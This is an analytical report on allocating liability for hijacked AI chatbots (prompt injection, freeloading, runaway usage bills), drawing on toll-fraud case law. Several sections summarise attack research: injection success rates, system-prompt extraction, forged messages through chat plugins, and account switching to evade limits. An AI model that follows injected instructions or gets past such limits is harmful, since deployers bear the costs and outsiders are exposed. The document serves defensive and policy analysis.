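The most practical objection to dividing losses by fault is that fault is expensive to prove. Shavell reports estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If a shop recovered $12,000 of its $36,000 bill by proving that the provider was careless, lawyers and courts might cost about another $12,000. Mistaken findings of fault add to the cost, because companies that fear them may take excessive care, for example by blocking honest customers.

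Clear duties reduce that cost. Records can show whether a deployer had switched on a spending limit, whereas deciding whether it took reasonable care may need expert witnesses. British firms told Frontier Economics that their rule's standard of customer caution was hard to apply. One firm rejected over 25% of its cases for failing that standard, while others never rejected a case for that reason. A sensible compromise would apply a fixed split to small bills and examine fault only when the loss is large enough to justify the expense. American regulators considered shared fault and liability caps for toll fraud in the 1990s.

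Clear duties also go out of date quickly. A limit on requests per visitor does little against a script that uses a thousand internet addresses. Under the test from the *Bolam* case of 1957, English law treats professionals as careful if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that industry standards could play this part for AI. A provider might then escape liability by following a standard that attackers had already learned to beat. Official rules are slow to change. The British evaluation appeared in July 2026, but the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* puts the decision on changes in May 2027, with up to six months more before they take effect. A duty that specifies a result, such as stopping service when charges reach the sum the deployer chose, should last longer than one that specifies a technique.

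Caps raise the opposite worry, that a company will stop taking care once it knows the most it can lose. In the hijack example, suppose a contract caps the provider's liability at $5,000. If the provider skips the hold while the deployer runs its limit, it faces a 4% chance of paying $5,000, or an expected $200 a year, which is less than the $300 hold. It therefore skips the hold, and the total yearly cost rises from $1,600 to $3,700. With any cap above $7,500, the expected payment exceeds $300 and the provider buys the hold. That threshold is less than a tenth of the loss, so even a fairly low cap can preserve the incentive to take care when the precaution is cheap.

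The British cap of £85,000 hardly affects care for a different reason, which is that more than 99% of reimbursable claims fall below it. Bankruptcy also works as a cap, because a shop with $20,000 in assets can't pay more than that whatever the contract says. A written cap above that sum wouldn't change the shop's behaviour, and one below it would protect the shop from ruin but weaken its reason to be careful. A contract can avoid most of this trade-off by capping liability only for a company that has met its stated duty. A provider that skipped its hold would still be liable for the full $80,000.

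## Who can prevent or stop a hijack most cheaply

A contract that ties liability to stated duties works only if each company can carry out its duty at a reasonable cost. The four views first differ on which companies can. People who would make the deployer pay point to the limits a shop can set on its own chatbot, while people who would make the provider pay point to the model's training, which no shop can change. Each side is right about some of the losses.

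### What each party can see and change

Besides the deployer, the provider and the end user, there is often a vendor whose ready-made chat software passes the user's messages to the model.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The chatbot's purpose, its customers and usually the conversations | Logins, requests per visitor, message length, topic filters, the tools the model may use |
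| Chatbot vendor | Traffic on every site it serves, if it runs the service itself | How the software handles messages, what the deployer's dashboard shows, limits for each site |
| Model provider | Usage on every account | Training, detection of unusual usage, account holds, spending caps |
| End user | Their own conversation | Their own conduct |

Only the deployer knows for certain that its chatbot exists to track parcels, so it can set limits that would ruin a general-purpose assistant. A limit of 300 tokens per answer hardly affects a customer with a missing parcel but makes the chatbot almost useless for writing programs. Because a coding tool sends far more text than it receives, the deployer also needs to limit incoming messages.

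These limits have to run on the server, because users can bypass a limit that exists only in the chat window. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free AI services into general-purpose access. Of the 1,588 routes these projects used, 83.2% sent requests straight to the service without opening its page or app.

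The hijacker could prevent the whole loss by stopping, but nobody else can cheaply make them stop. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly forbade at least one practice that hijacking projects rely on. The study covered only people who ignored the rules, so it doesn't show how many others the rules deterred. Honest users can do even less to prevent a hijack, because they normally can't see instructions hidden in a web page.

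### How well models resist injected instructions

Training is the provider's main tool, and it has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override a deployer's instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so the model may have been trained on similar attacks.

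A harder, outside benchmark used 1,810 attacks supplied by the security firm Gray Swan on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different versions of the test. Anthropic has since called a newer model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on an external benchmark of this kind.

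The Decoder based its headline on a separate result, in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The true failure rate could still be about 2%. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, reports broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable".

Providers can also add safeguards around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that extra safeguards cut the hijack rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5% in Anthropic's May 2026 tests. A shop could not have achieved that reduction by rewriting its system prompt.

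The risk of a hijack depends on the application as well as the model, and the deployer chooses how the model is used. In an earlier report, VentureBeat described tests of Opus 4.6 in which all 200 hijack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 would work was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

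Small failure rates also add up. If a model resists 99.99% of attempts and a script makes 100 attempts on each of 300 shops, about three of the 30,000 attempts will succeed. A provider monitoring all 300 shops might well notice the 29,997 failed attempts.

### Rules outside the model

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) recommends defences at the point of entry and at every later stage of an attack, because the harm depends on what the application allows the model to do.

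In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) placed three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them, learning from each refusal. They tested nine set-ups, including one with no defence, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed, the weakest after 39 rounds of ten attacks and the strongest after 277. Filters that checked the finished answer for text from the system prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

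The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because Deep and colleagues counted a leak only when the secret appeared word for word, which is what the filter looked for. A reworded or encoded secret would have passed the filter and counted as safe. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing. Still, nobody can persuade a fixed check to make an exception. Such a check suits anything the deployer can specify in advance, such as a password or a refund above $50, but a deployer cannot list every off-topic answer.

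*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested fixed rules on actions. Two small open-weight models were given 13 tasks and 12 tools, some of which could send email, delete files or change equipment settings. A program between the model and the tools allowed only the actions that the user's original request called for. One model tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 64% of its 156 attack runs, and the other in 84%. The program let the attack through in 2 runs (1.3%) for the first model and 12 runs (7.7%) for the second.

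Defences inside the model's input worked less consistently. A warning in the prompt barely changed how often the smaller model obeyed the attacker, from 67% to 65%, but reduced the larger model's rate from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector reduced it to 12% and 0%. The attacks did not adapt to the defences, and both models were far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the results are better evidence about the rules than about current models.

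How well argument checks work depends on who writes them. Against 33 attack variants, a careless version would have let through 18, a more thorough version 6, and the strictest version 1. A shop with five employees would probably write the careless version. It would do better to buy checks that a vendor or provider has tested, or to give the chatbot no tools that can hurt anyone.

Human approval is the other outside check. OpenAI tested a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting. On confusing workplace tasks, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. But user confirmation protects only honest users. A hijacker who asks a shop's chatbot for a refund will confirm the request, so the shop's staff have to approve it instead.

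Aljumaily and colleagues simulated staff approval rather than testing it on real reviewers. Their strictest rules combined with human review cut average harm by 62%, but sent 0.57 requests per honest task to a person. At that rate, an assistant handling 500 honest tasks a day would need 285 approvals, or nearly five hours of work at a minute each. Without the fixed rules, a persistent attacker in the simulation eventually wore the reviewers down.

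### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that resists every injection may still write Python for a user who simply asks, because the application often has no instruction against it. Damianakis and Psounis would count tricking a translation tool into writing code as an injection, but one that breaks only the application's rules and doesn't bypass the model's safety training. Providers test mostly for injections that cause harm. They also treat refusing legitimate requests as a fault, while a restaurant wants its chatbot to refuse requests unrelated to its business. OpenAI, for example, counts it as progress that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer legitimate requests.

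*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few tests of this ability. It gave each model 21 jobs, such as bank assistant or medical scheduler, with detailed lists of allowed and forbidden subjects. Each model then faced 50 genuine questions per job and 3,351 factual quiz questions on unrelated subjects, with each quiz question asked once plainly and once disguised to look relevant to the job. The table gives the rounded English results for commercial models.

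| Model | Genuine questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a reminder | 57% | 100% | 94% |

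The strongest models did well on all three measures, while the cheaper ones failed in different ways. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But many real system prompts are much vaguer than the ones tested, so chatbots on real websites may refuse less.

The reminder in the last row was a sentence added after each message, telling the model to focus on its system prompt. It would be a bad deal for most shops. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 500 are disguised coding questions costing $0.02 each. The reminder would block about 282 more of them and save $5.65, but it would also turn away about 3,800 more of the 9,500 honest requests. At those prices the shop should tolerate the disguised coding questions, limit its spending and perhaps pay for a better model.

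### The vendor's share of the problem

*Wild Chatbots*, a poster by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, covered 20 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Eight of them, used by over 1,500 websites, accepted the visitor's copy of the conversation without checking whether the visitor had altered it. Neither the deployer nor the provider had created this serious flaw.

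*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) covered 17 chatbot plugins on 10,417 websites. Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 of those sites, let a visitor pass off invented messages as the chatbot's own or, in seven cases, as the shop's instructions. In controlled tests, this raised the success rate for unauthorised tasks such as coding from 0–25% to 25–100%, depending on the set-up. The provider trains the model to favour the shop's instructions, but that training works only if the plugin labels messages correctly.

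A careful shop could hardly have discovered the forged messages, because none of the affected plugins showed them in the shop's dashboard. With three of the plugins, the messages did appear in the provider's logs, which a shop could open if it knew to look. Under a rule that divides losses by fault, the shop would have to explain an attack that its own records omit.

The vendors could have avoided the flaw at modest cost, since the other nine plugins avoided it. After the researchers reported it, the maker of the most popular plugin fixed it, which protected roughly half the affected sites at once. Many of the other sites remained vulnerable. The study left out larger products such as Zendesk and Intercom, so it provides little evidence about chatbots at big companies.

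Strongly worded system prompts still blocked most attempts to give the chatbot unrelated work, so the deployer bears some responsibility. The prompts gave much less protection against attempts to misuse its tools. Vendors also contributed to a second risk, because fifteen plugins could collect text from a shop's own pages without separating the shop's words from its customers' reviews. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 online shops and found that 13 were already feeding such outside text to their chatbots, but did not determine whether anyone had attacked those shops.

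Spending limits also depend on who holds the account with the model provider. With some plugins, the website's owner holds it and pays for the tokens directly. With others, the vendor holds it and charges each site a regular fee based on usage. In that case, the provider sees one large customer and probably can't tell which site a hijacker is using, so only the vendor can easily cut off one site's chatbot without stopping the rest.

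### What the limits cost honest customers

A spending cap limits the bill even if no one understands the attack, but it can also cut off honest customers. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 sites, 162 had a visible chatbot and 37 of those did not work, 13 of them because they had run out of their OpenAI quota. The study does not show whether hijackers had used up the quotas or the owners had stopped paying.

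Busy days cause the same problem without any hijacker. The $50 daily cap suggested earlier is twice the cost of the shop's normal traffic. During a sale with three times the usual number of customers, the chat would stop two thirds of the way through the day. The shop can raise the cap beforehand if someone remembers to, and limits per visitor make it less likely that one person uses up everybody's share.

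In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on longer jobs when a malicious outside tool returns long results to an AI agent. Many agents resend the earlier conversation with each new request, so the deployer pays for the same text repeatedly. If each result has T tokens and the agent makes N requests, the repeated text comes to T × N(N − 1)/2 tokens. Twenty requests with 1,000-token results add 190,000 tokens.

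In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a $0.10 cap would have cut off 51 of 69 attack sessions and no honest ones, the most expensive of which cost $0.025. But when they tried the cap on 24 longer honest jobs, only 13 succeeded, compared with 22 under a budget that grew as the job made progress. This is less of a problem for support chats because honest conversations are short. At the prices assumed earlier, $0.10 would pay for 40 support questions but only a fifth of one request from a connected coding tool.

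The deployer has to add such protection itself or buy it. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for software that connects tools to models and found visible safeguards against runaway costs in only 71. Some developers may keep their safeguards outside these repositories, where the scan would miss them.

Logins slow everyone down and drive some customers away. They also stop fewer freeloaders than one might expect, because software can switch accounts when one reaches its limit. Hou and colleagues found account selection or switching in 19.1% of the routes they examined, so per-account limits may still work against many of the others. About half the projects drew on DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT, whose owners run both the model and the application, so even companies that control everything except the user's conduct have not kept freeloaders out.

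Because hijacks are rare, a provider that suspends every account it suspects can hurt far more companies than it helps. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are hijacked on a given day, a detector that catches 90% of hijacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers would flag 90 hijacked accounts and 999 honest ones. The provider can reduce the damage by sending a warning first and stopping service only at a limit the customer chose, but a script can spend a lot before a sleeping owner sees the warning.

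### The cheapest party for each loss

A token cap would not have helped the Instagram users whose accounts intruders took over through Meta's assistant, because a password reset uses very few tokens. The missing check on email addresses would have protected them, but it would not have kept freeloaders out of the chat.

| Loss | Cheapest party and measure | How sure | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
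| Usage bill, deployer has its own account | Deployer, by setting a cap that the provider has built | Fairly sure | How often caps stop honest traffic |
| Usage bill, rented chatbot | Vendor, with a cap for each site | Fairly sure | Whether vendors can separate each site's usage |
| Usage bill from a stolen key | Deployer before the theft, provider afterwards | Unsure | How fast providers notice, and how many honest accounts they stop |
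| Bad deals and refunds | Deployer, with fixed limits and staff approval for large sums | Very sure | Little more than a record of refunds before and after |
| Harm to outsiders | Whoever connects the tool, usually the deployer | Sure for actions, less sure for leaked information | Tests of fixed rules on current models with attackers who adapt |
| Investigation and repair | Whoever controls the conversation records | Moderately sure | Published repair costs with and without full logs |

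The deployer and the provider share the first row because a spending cap depends on both. The deployer knows what an ordinary day costs, and the provider already counts the tokens and can build the cutoff once for all its customers. If the provider offers no cap, the deployer's failure to set one is much easier to excuse. A stolen key is the hardest case because only the provider's controls still work once a thief has it.

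Better training makes injection rarer, but a single permission check is currently a cheaper way to prevent harm to outsiders, and it does not depend on how persuasive the attacker is. That could change if injection succeeded only once in several million attempts across all the models deployers buy, because the provider's training would then make many separate checks unnecessary. The published results cover mainly the strongest models, so a shop that picks a cheaper one cannot assume it is equally robust.

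A provider could settle much of the argument about caps by turning on a generous default cap for a random half of its new accounts, letting owners change it, and comparing disputed bills and hours of lost service between the two halves. Providers could also add tests with off-topic requests to their system cards at little expense, as long as they publish the share of genuine questions the model still answers. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

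## What happened when telephone customers had to pay for toll fraud

A spending cap protects a small shop from a ruinous AI bill only if the shop knows it needs one. American businesses had a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when strangers ran up large bills on their telephone lines through toll fraud and the businesses usually had to pay. Carriers defended this by arguing that customers guard their equipment only if they bear the loss. Two decades of disputes offer some evidence on whether the carriers were right.

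### How strangers made calls through a company's switchboard

A private branch exchange (PBX) is a business's own telephone switchboard. Many had a remote access feature for staff away from the office. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate and international calls, explained the danger of this feature in a public warning, *Telecommunications Toll Fraud* (1992). A sales agent, for example, would call the PBX, sometimes on a toll-free 800 number that the company paid for, and enter an authorisation code. The PBX then gave the agent a new dial tone, and the company paid for any call the agent made with it.

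A criminal could call the same number and have a computer try codes until one worked. The company then owed for the outgoing calls, and for the incoming ones too if they came over its 800 number. Some voicemail systems also gave callers a dial tone.

The FCC told businesses to use long codes and change them often, to turn off features they didn't need, and to consider shutting the system down outside working hours. Businesses could also ask their telephone company to block countries they never called. Most of these precautions were cheap, so the customer looks like the least-cost avoider, provided it knew about the risk.

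The long-distance carrier lost money when it cancelled a fraudulent bill, because it still owed other companies for the calls. A local telephone company charged it for connecting each call, and a foreign company charged it for completing the call abroad. If a carrier billed $100 for a call and owed $60 of that to others, cancelling the bill would leave it $60 out of pocket. A British article, *Telecoms Fraud Liability and Responsibility*, says that carriers along the chain expect full payment, including their profit margin, even for fraudulent calls.

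Many of the criminals make their money from these payments. In international revenue share fraud, they arrange to receive part of the fee for calls to an expensive foreign number, then use hacked switchboards to call it. McInnes, in *A Multi-Level Governance Framework for Increasing Awareness and Reducing Cyber Misuse*, puts the proceeds of toll fraud at billions of dollars a year.

### The FCC's decisions

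Long-distance carriers at the time had to file a tariff, a public document setting out their prices and terms, and charge according to it. AT&T's tariff required customers to pay for calls that originated at their numbers, with no exception for calls they had not authorised.

Chartways Technologies challenged that rule after AT&T noticed an unusual number of calls to Pakistan from Chartways' PBX. The FCC's staff ruled against Chartways in 1991, and the commissioners agreed in August 1993. According to the summary in the FCC's notice *Telecom Fraud* (1994), Chartways conceded that it could have restricted calls into and out of its PBX at any time. It had done nothing to detect or prevent fraud, and there was no evidence that AT&T had been careless. The FCC also accepted that AT&T could not monitor calls in real time or tell which ones were authorised.

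The FCC decided *United Artists* the same month and reached the opposite result. Strangers had made calls from payphones owned by United Artists, and AT&T billed United Artists for them. United Artists had told the local telephone company not to assign a long-distance carrier to its lines, ordered services that warned operators of billing restrictions, and reported suspicious calls. AT&T's tariff bound only a "customer" who had ordered service. The FCC reasoned that a payphone owner who took no precautions might count as having ordered the calls by default, but that United Artists had done enough to avoid this.

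A federal court in San Diego applied this test to a health centre in *AT&T Corp. v. Community Health Group* (1995). The centre had chosen a different long-distance carrier, but an intruder used its PBX to make calls over AT&T's network. Its staff said they had never heard of toll fraud, and the centre had relied on the companies that leased and maintained its equipment. The court found that the centre had become AT&T's "inadvertent" customer by taking no precautions, and made it pay $82,180.28.

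Directel, another PBX owner, argued that AT&T should have warned it about the risk. The FCC rejected that argument in 1996, as it had in *Chartways*. Directel had also done nothing to control access to its PBX systems, according to *What to do when telecom fraud occurs*, a guide from TransNexus, which sells fraud prevention software.

The FCC's *Ascom Communications, Inc. v. Sprint Communications Company, L.P.* (2000) concerned a call block that failed. Ascom ran payphones in New York and paid the local company, New York Telephone, to block direct-dialled international calls. Some of the company's switches were wrongly programmed, and in 1992 callers used at least 352 of Ascom's payphones to call abroad. New York Telephone knew about the fault in July but did not explain it to Ascom until 13 October. Sprint, which had carried many of the calls, wanted $818,865.70.

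The FCC held that Ascom had ordered Sprint's service for only the 110 payphones whose numbers it had sent to Sprint, so Sprint could not charge it for the other 242. New York Telephone's tariff limited its liability except in cases of wilful misconduct, but the FCC found that its failure to repair the block or warn Ascom in time was wilful misconduct. It therefore had to compensate Ascom for charges on the payphones with the paid-for block. The FCC left the exact sums for later, but Ascom calculated from incomplete records that it owed Sprint at most $245,764.84. On that figure, Sprint would lose about $573,000 because of another company's fault. Charging whoever had ordered the service therefore did not always put the loss on the party that could have prevented it.

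The last decision was the FCC's *Gerri Murphy Realty, Inc. v. AT&T Corporation* (2001). In September 1999, intruders called a Georgia estate agency's 800 number and used it to dial abroad. AT&T noticed and rang the agency, but the fraudulent calls continued for several days. AT&T said the agency at first refused to let it block the area codes involved, while the agency said it had followed all of AT&T's advice. AT&T sought $90,270.89 from the agency.

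The agency argued that it had no control over the system the intruders had used, a service it rented from the local telephone company. The FCC replied that physical control did not matter. The agency had chosen the system without consulting AT&T and could have ordered options that restricted outgoing calls. AT&T had no duty to warn the agency about toll fraud or to tell it about plans that would have limited the agency's liability, although the FCC agreed that the information would have been useful. AT&T also owed nothing for reacting slowly, because its tariff made it liable only for wilful misconduct.

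TransNexus counts five FCC decisions on fraud complaints and says that four clearly favoured the carrier. But its own summaries include only two such rulings, *Chartways* and *Directel*. The Georgia estate agency's case is a third. The list leaves out *Ascom*.

In these disputes, the companies that had taken precautions ran payphones, where fraud was an everyday risk. The health centre had never heard of toll fraud until the bill arrived, so the prospect of liability could not have encouraged it to take precautions. Court cases are a skewed sample, however, because businesses whose precautions worked had no bill to dispute.

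### The rule the FCC considered

Later in 1993 the FCC proposed new rules. It cited industry and Secret Service estimates that telephone fraud of all kinds cost between $1 billion and $5 billion a year, or 0.6% to 2.9% of the industry's annual billings of about $175 billion. The wide range suggests that nobody had a good measure of the losses. Witnesses also told the FCC that prosecutions were rare because cases took a lot of work and often ended in suspended sentences or short jail terms.

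Pacific Mutual, a life insurer that AT&T had billed for fraudulent calls, had asked the FCC to divide such losses among customers, carriers and equipment suppliers by comparative fault. Other victims supported the request. One of them, the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer, said it had lost $250,000 despite adding access codes and reporting strange bills, and that AT&T had taken two years to finish investigating.

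The most practical proposal came from the Securities Industries Association, which represented large telephone users. Carriers would have to offer monitoring at a cost-based price, and each customer would choose the traffic level that would trigger an alarm. The carrier would pay for the fraud if it failed to warn the customer within 30 minutes of the alarm or to restrict service when the customer asked. The customer would pay if it had not bought the monitoring or had ignored a warning.

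The fraud against the health centre lasted seven days before AT&T gave a warning, and the charges averaged about $490 an hour. If the charges had built up evenly and set off the alarm immediately, a warning after 30 minutes would have stopped the loss at about $245.

AT&T replied that the rules Pacific Mutual wanted would increase fraud by removing customers' reason to secure their systems. Southwestern Bell made the same argument against a cap on customers' losses. The argument is strong against the airlines' proposal, under which carriers would forgive charges from at least the first two billing cycles in which anyone detected fraud. A business could then ignore its switchboard for months at no cost. But the argument is weak against the 30-minute rule, which would still have charged customers who did nothing.

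Carriers had a better argument when they said they lacked the information to detect fraud. LiTel, a long-distance company, said it could not tell fraudulent PBX calls from legitimate ones. Allnet, another carrier, said that only the PBX's owner could know whether an outgoing call had come in from outside. Allnet also wanted the right to refuse risky customers if it had to insure them, and wanted local companies to cancel their own charges for any fraudulent calls it had to forgive.

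Florida had already adopted a fault-based rule for payphone fraud in February 1993. An owner who bought call screening owed nothing for certain kinds of fraudulent calls. The local carrier paid if its screening had failed, and the long-distance carrier paid if it had not checked the call against the local carrier's database. The FCC saw merit in the rule but wanted to know how it had worked before adopting it nationally. Carriers objected that owners were already failing to use the available protection, and Bell Atlantic reported that in some areas only a minority bought screening. If so, the risk of liability had not persuaded most owners there to buy it.

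The FCC tentatively concluded that tariffs were unreasonable if they did not recognise a duty to warn customers about fraud. It reasoned that customers who did not know they were liable would not protect themselves, and that carriers would not invest in prevention if fraud cost them nothing. It also proposed prominent warnings on the packaging of telephone equipment, and asked for comments on comparative fault. But the FCC acknowledged in 2001 that it had never adopted a rule on the duty to warn.

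### The $50 limit and AT&T's caps

Telephone calling cards provide a rough comparison. A caller could enter a card's number at any telephone and charge the call to the cardholder's account. Under federal law, the cardholder owed at most $50 for unauthorised use, so the telephone companies had to absorb the rest. If companies take more care when they are liable, the telephone companies should have guarded cards more closely than switchboards.

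Carriers apparently did work to prevent fraud when they bore the losses. AT&T told the FCC that it checked every calling card call against a database before connecting it, so that it could block suspicious calls. The local companies that ran such databases updated them around the clock, and all ten that the FCC investigated had a fraud control programme. According to the Securities Industries Association, carriers had cracked down so hard on card fraud that criminals moved to switchboards, where carriers had no reason to stop them. Florida's regulator said that AT&T had protected its own payphones from the kind of fraud for which it billed other payphone owners.

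The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The association represented large customers who wanted carriers to pay. Carriers had to check card numbers anyway to know whom to bill, whereas PBX calls came in on lines they already billed. And the $50 limit did not end card fraud. In 1992 the FCC warned that thieves were stealing card numbers every day.

By late 1993 AT&T, MCI and Sprint all sold programmes to help businesses detect switchboard fraud, and the FCC noted that such services had multiplied over the previous 18 months. Science Dynamics, an equipment maker, had a system that capped selected customers' monthly long-distance usage. But many who wrote to the FCC complained that carriers had little reason to buy such products while customers bore the losses.

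By 2001 AT&T's tariff included liability caps, which the FCC described when it ruled against the Georgia estate agency.

| AT&T plan | Most the customer owed for fraud before AT&T's warning | If the customer noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, the default | $25,000 | 50% off |
| NetProtect Plus | $2,000 | 50% off |
| NetProtect Premium | $0, lasting until two hours after the warning | Nothing to reduce |

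The caps gave both AT&T and its customers a reason to act. On the basic plan, AT&T bore any loss above $25,000 until it warned the customer, so it could lose money by being slow. A customer who noticed $20,000 of fraud before AT&T did would save $10,000, which encouraged customers to check their calls. After the warning, the customer was liable for further losses and so had a reason to fix the security weakness quickly. That may be why the estate agency owed far more than $25,000, since the calls continued for days after AT&T first phoned.

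The basic cap still left customers liable for up to $25,000. A small firm that could not survive a bill that size needed one of the better plans, and AT&T had no duty to tell customers about them.

### What a contract could make the customer pay

In 2010 California's telephone regulator limited how far a carrier could enforce its contract terms. The Utility Consumers' Action Network, a consumer group, brought the complaint against the carrier, Mpower, over its treatment of the Edelweiss Flower Salon in San Diego. Mpower had billed the shop $3,223.14 for 28 calls to satellite phones made on its fax line in 2006, at $14.67 a minute. Mpower thought that hackers had probably got in through the shop's internet connection. When the owner would not pay, Mpower cut off all her lines and then charged her $1,349.58 for ending the contract early.

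The contract required customers to "adequately secure" their equipment. Mpower argued that any successful hack proved the security had been inadequate. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Complaint and Finding Telephone Charges Unreasonable Under Section 451* (2010) held that the clause was unconscionable if read that way, because it let the carrier alone decide whether the customer had been careful enough. The shop had a firewall and antivirus software, which was reasonable for a small business at the time. Mpower's fraud warning had mentioned only voicemail and PBX systems, and the shop had neither.

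The regulator also criticised Mpower's handling of the complaint. Mpower took more than five weeks to begin a serious investigation. It then learned that six other customers had reported similar calls and that the same scheme had hit other carriers' customers, but it did not tell the shop. The disputed charges for all seven customers came to only $5,331.93. The ruling covered only a preprinted contract that a small business could not negotiate, and left open whether a carrier could shift the loss onto a sophisticated customer that had bargained over the terms.

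An English printing firm, Frip Finishing, won a similar dispute in 2014. Hackers broke into its telephone system on a Saturday night in October 2011 and had made 10,366 calls by 10:22 on Monday morning, most of them to a premium-rate number in Poland. Its internet telephone provider, Voiceflex, billed the firm £35,560.20. Printweek's *Frip Finishing warns of SIP fraud risk after falling victim to £35k hack* reports that the firm's normal bill for the service was around £10 a month.

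In *Frontier Systems Ltd (t/a Voiceflex) v Frip Finishing Ltd* (2014), the judge found that the contract required Frip to pay only for calls it made itself, unless it had broken the contract in some relevant way. He accepted that Frip had an implied duty to take reasonable steps to secure its network, but Voiceflex could not show what Frip had done wrong. An expert said the industry generally regarded the system's eight-digit password as strong, and nobody could prove that Frip had left a port open to the internet.

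Frip's equipment could handle at most 20 calls at once, but the hackers made far more simultaneous calls than that because most of the traffic bypassed the equipment and went straight through Voiceflex. Voiceflex had a counter for simultaneous calls but had not switched it on. This did not affect the result, because the judge found that the contract set no limit on simultaneous calls. Still, Voiceflex seems to have had an easy way to stop most of the fraud.

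The judge left room for a claim against a careless customer, so the law blog Technology's Legal Edge went too far when it concluded that without clear terms the provider pays even if the customer has not properly secured its network. In *Business Services Brokers v Beveridge*, Victoria's Court of Appeal relied on a contract's wording in much the same way. Someone had stolen a customer's mobile phone in Barcelona and used its SIM card to divert more than 1,000 hours of calls in under 20 hours. The court held that the customer did not owe the $34,945 bill.

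Such victories depend on wording that a provider can change. Five months after the hack, Voiceflex added a fraud clause to its standard terms that made security the customer's responsibility. The TransNexus guide quotes a Comcast clause that makes business customers pay for fraudulent use. It also lists a doctor's office in Maryland that lost $2 million in 2015 and a seven-person architecture firm in Georgia that lost $166,000 in 2014. TransNexus picked striking cases to sell its software, but they show that some small businesses were still unprotected more than twenty years after *Chartways*.

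### Web forms that send text messages

A newer fraud, which the industry calls SMS pumping or artificially inflated traffic, requires no break-in. Many websites text a one-time code to any number that a visitor types into a form. A fraudster writes a script that enters thousands of numbers on a network that shares its fees for incoming texts. The website's owner pays a messaging firm for every text, the messaging firm pays the networks, and part of the money reaches the fraudster. If texts to one country cost $0.20 each, a script that requests 20,000 codes overnight costs the website's owner $4,000.

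The website's owner usually pays. Twilio, one of the largest messaging firms, makes customers responsible under its terms for all use of their accounts. It also lets them choose which countries their forms can text and sells tools that block suspicious requests. A business that serves only Canada can avoid most of this fraud by blocking texts to all other countries.

Even large companies have failed to take such precautions or found them insufficient. In February 2023 Elon Musk said that fake texts were costing Twitter $60 million a year, though the figure also helped to justify sending login codes by text only to paying subscribers. The security company Enea and the research firm Mobilesquared estimated that fraudulent texts cost businesses $1.16 billion in 2023. The Communications Fraud Control Association, an industry group, estimated that telecom fraud of all kinds cost $38.95 billion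 worldwide that year, or about 2.5% of the industry's revenue.

That share falls within the FCC's range for 1993. The two estimates cover different places and types of fraud, so comparing them can't rule out improvement. But they provide no evidence that three decades of charging business customers made fraud a minor problem.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The fraudulent texts most resemble off-purpose use of a chatbot, because the form works as designed and the only problem is who uses it and why. The FCC held in *Chartways* that a business with a toll-free 800 number had "implicitly authorized any call utilizing the service", because the point of such a number is to let strangers call. A shop that opens a support chat to everyone is in much the same position when a visitor asks the chatbot for a Python script. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, which overrides the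 shop's instructions.

Toll fraud usually exploited equipment that the carrier had neither made nor chosen. AT&T had nothing to do with the estate agency's telephone system, and a PBX owner could turn off remote access without losing its telephones. In a hijacked chatbot, part of the weakness is in the provider's own model, which the deployer can't turn off without turning off the chatbot. The telephone decisions therefore support charging the deployer for failing to set limits that it could have set, but not for the model's mistakes.

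Model providers can also monitor and control usage better than AT&T could. The FCC excused AT&T partly because it could not monitor calls in real time in the early 1990s. A model provider can enforce a limit that the customer has chosen, so that excuse does not apply to it. *Ascom* is a useful precedent for cases where that limit fails. A provider that sells a hard spending cap, knows it does not work and says nothing should bear the charges above the cap.

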